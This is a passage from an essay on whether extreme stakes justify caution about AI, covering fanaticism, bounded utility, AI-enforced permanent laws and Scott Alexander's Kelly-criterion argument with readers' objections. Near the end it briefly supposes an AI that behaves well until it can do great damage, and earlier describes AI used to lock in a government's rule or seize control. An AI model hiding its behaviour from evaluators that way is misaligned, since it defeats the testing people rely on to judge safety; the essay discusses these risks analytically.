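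Bostrom's numbers are so large that almost any effect on humanity's survival seems to outweigh everything else. Even on his cautious estimate, about 10^30 biological people would live in a settled supercluster over a billion years. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 would save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. By this reasoning, a donor would have to fund it ahead of a hospital certain to save thousands. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, or even be sure that the project would not raise the risk.

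The St Petersburg game raises the same problem. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payout is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play.

One solution is to say that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports this with the example of a future in which a hundred billion people are free, safe and wonderfully happy. It seems wrong to give up a guarantee of that future for a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, no matter how much better.

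But the same essay describes serious problems with such a limit. How much good an action does would depend on how close the universe already was to the limit, so the happiness of ancient societies or distant aliens could affect what we ought to do today. Bad outcomes also seem to have no similar limit, since a world of people in agony gets worse if it becomes ten times as large. Limiting only good outcomes would lead to another kind of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a vast hell could outweigh everything good about the future, and human extinction might even look desirable.

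Fanaticism is less of a problem for AI, because the probabilities people argue about are not tiny. Lowering the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent would save 82 million people now alive on average, which matters even without counting 10^30 future lives. Supporters of accelerating AI also rely on small chances of enormous gains when they appeal to lives lasting billions of years. It would be inconsistent to accept that reasoning for people now alive but reject it for future generations.

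### Permanent losses short of extinction

Some losses could last as long as extinction without killing anyone. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how a government might use advanced AI to make its laws permanent. It could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies in several places. Officials could occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers who no longer aged could also stay in power indefinitely, whereas death has so far limited how long any dictator could rule. One reader asks what would happen if several such systems had conflicting aims. The systems might fight until one won, or keep changing as they competed, in which case nothing would be permanent until the contest ended.

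Putting human survival above everything else could therefore be a mistake. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists with biological weapons give humanity a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government could remove the danger, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5 per cent worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about survival would choose the government, despite its lower expected value.

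The same calculation applies to AI policy. A worldwide pause that needed permanent surveillance might do more harm than good if it lowered the risk of extinction by only one percentage point. A pause that did the same 5 per cent damage but lowered the risk by 20 points would be well worth it. But racing ahead could also lead to permanent tyranny, if the first company or country to build superintelligence used it to take control of the others.

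### Betting everything

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a different argument for caution in reply to Aaronson. He agrees that opponents of nuclear power did great harm, but thinks AI is a different kind of gamble. He uses the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling and finance for deciding how much to bet.

Imagine a casino that lets you bet on a coin toss at even odds, so that you either double your stake or lose it. You are slightly psychic and guess right 75 per cent of the time. If *p* is the chance of winning and a win pays *b* times the stake, the Kelly criterion tells you to bet this share of your money each time:

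*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* = 0.75 − 0.25/1 = 0.5.

The table compares larger and smaller bets. The last column gives the growth per bet for a gambler who wins exactly three times in four.

| Share of money staked | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | Loses everything |

Staking all your money on every bet gives the highest average. If you start with $1,000, you will have about $7,600 on average after five bets, but there is a 76 per cent chance that you will have nothing. After 50 bets the average is over $600 billion, but all of it comes from the roughly one-in-two-million chance that you win every time. If you instead stake half your money each time and win at the usual rate, you will have about $690,000 after 50 bets.

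Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets that society should usually take. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were losing bets, but most people survived them and could use what they had learned. A technology that could destroy the world is different because it stakes everything. He compares ten technologies like nuclear power with ten like AI, giving each an even chance of going well. After the first ten, some people have died in accidents and everyone else is probably safe and rich. With the second ten, the chance that humanity survives them all is

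(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

The even odds are only an illustration. If each such technology carried a 5 per cent risk, humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 99 per cent. Alexander accepts that every technology carries some minute risk of catastrophe, and doesn't want people to give up AI for ever.

### Does the Kelly criterion apply to AI?

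Several of Alexander's readers objected that he had misused the Kelly criterion. It gives the highest expected utility only if utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of your money is worth the same to you. If every extra dollar were worth as much as the last, you should bet everything every time, even though you would almost certainly go broke. Another reader pointed out a reason to use the criterion that does not depend on utility. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different share.

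Neither justification gives an acceptable level of risk for AI. With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the criterion would forbid even a one in a billion chance of extinction. It would also have ruled out trying the first vaccine. The other justification requires a long series of bets, so it may not apply to a decision that people make only once.

The criterion also assumes that a gambler can choose how much to stake. One reader argued that it therefore supports developing AI in small steps. On this view, a chess program was one bet and ChatGPT another, and developers can raise the stakes as long as the results are good. This is sensible while failures are small and easy to see, but Alexander worries about an AI that pretends to work well until it can do great damage. Success with weaker systems would then be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, so the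 last small step could still put everything at stake.

Another reader replied that refusing a technology also risks everything, because refusal makes sense only if the critics are certainly right. That overstates the case. People who refuse this year can change their minds next year, and they can be unsure about AI and still think the odds too poor. The objection is partly right if other dangers could destroy humanity while it waits, though at 0.1 per cent a year they would take about 105 years to add up to a 10 per cent risk. Since both choices then risk everything, the Kelly criterion can't settle which is better, and we have to compare the chances of survival, as in the 20-year example.

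The risk also depends on whether AI is one gamble or many. If a single successful launch would protect humanity from then on, an even chance of disaster would leave a 50 per cent chance of survival, which is bad but far better than 1 in 1,024. In practice, developers release a series of increasingly powerful models, and several might be dangerous. Twenty launches with a 1 per cent risk each would together carry an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, although each might look acceptable on its own.

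These objections do not defeat Alexander's best point, because it does not depend on a series of bets or a particular kind of utility. Technology has a good record partly because people lived through its failures and corrected them, which they could not do if the first serious failure killed everyone.
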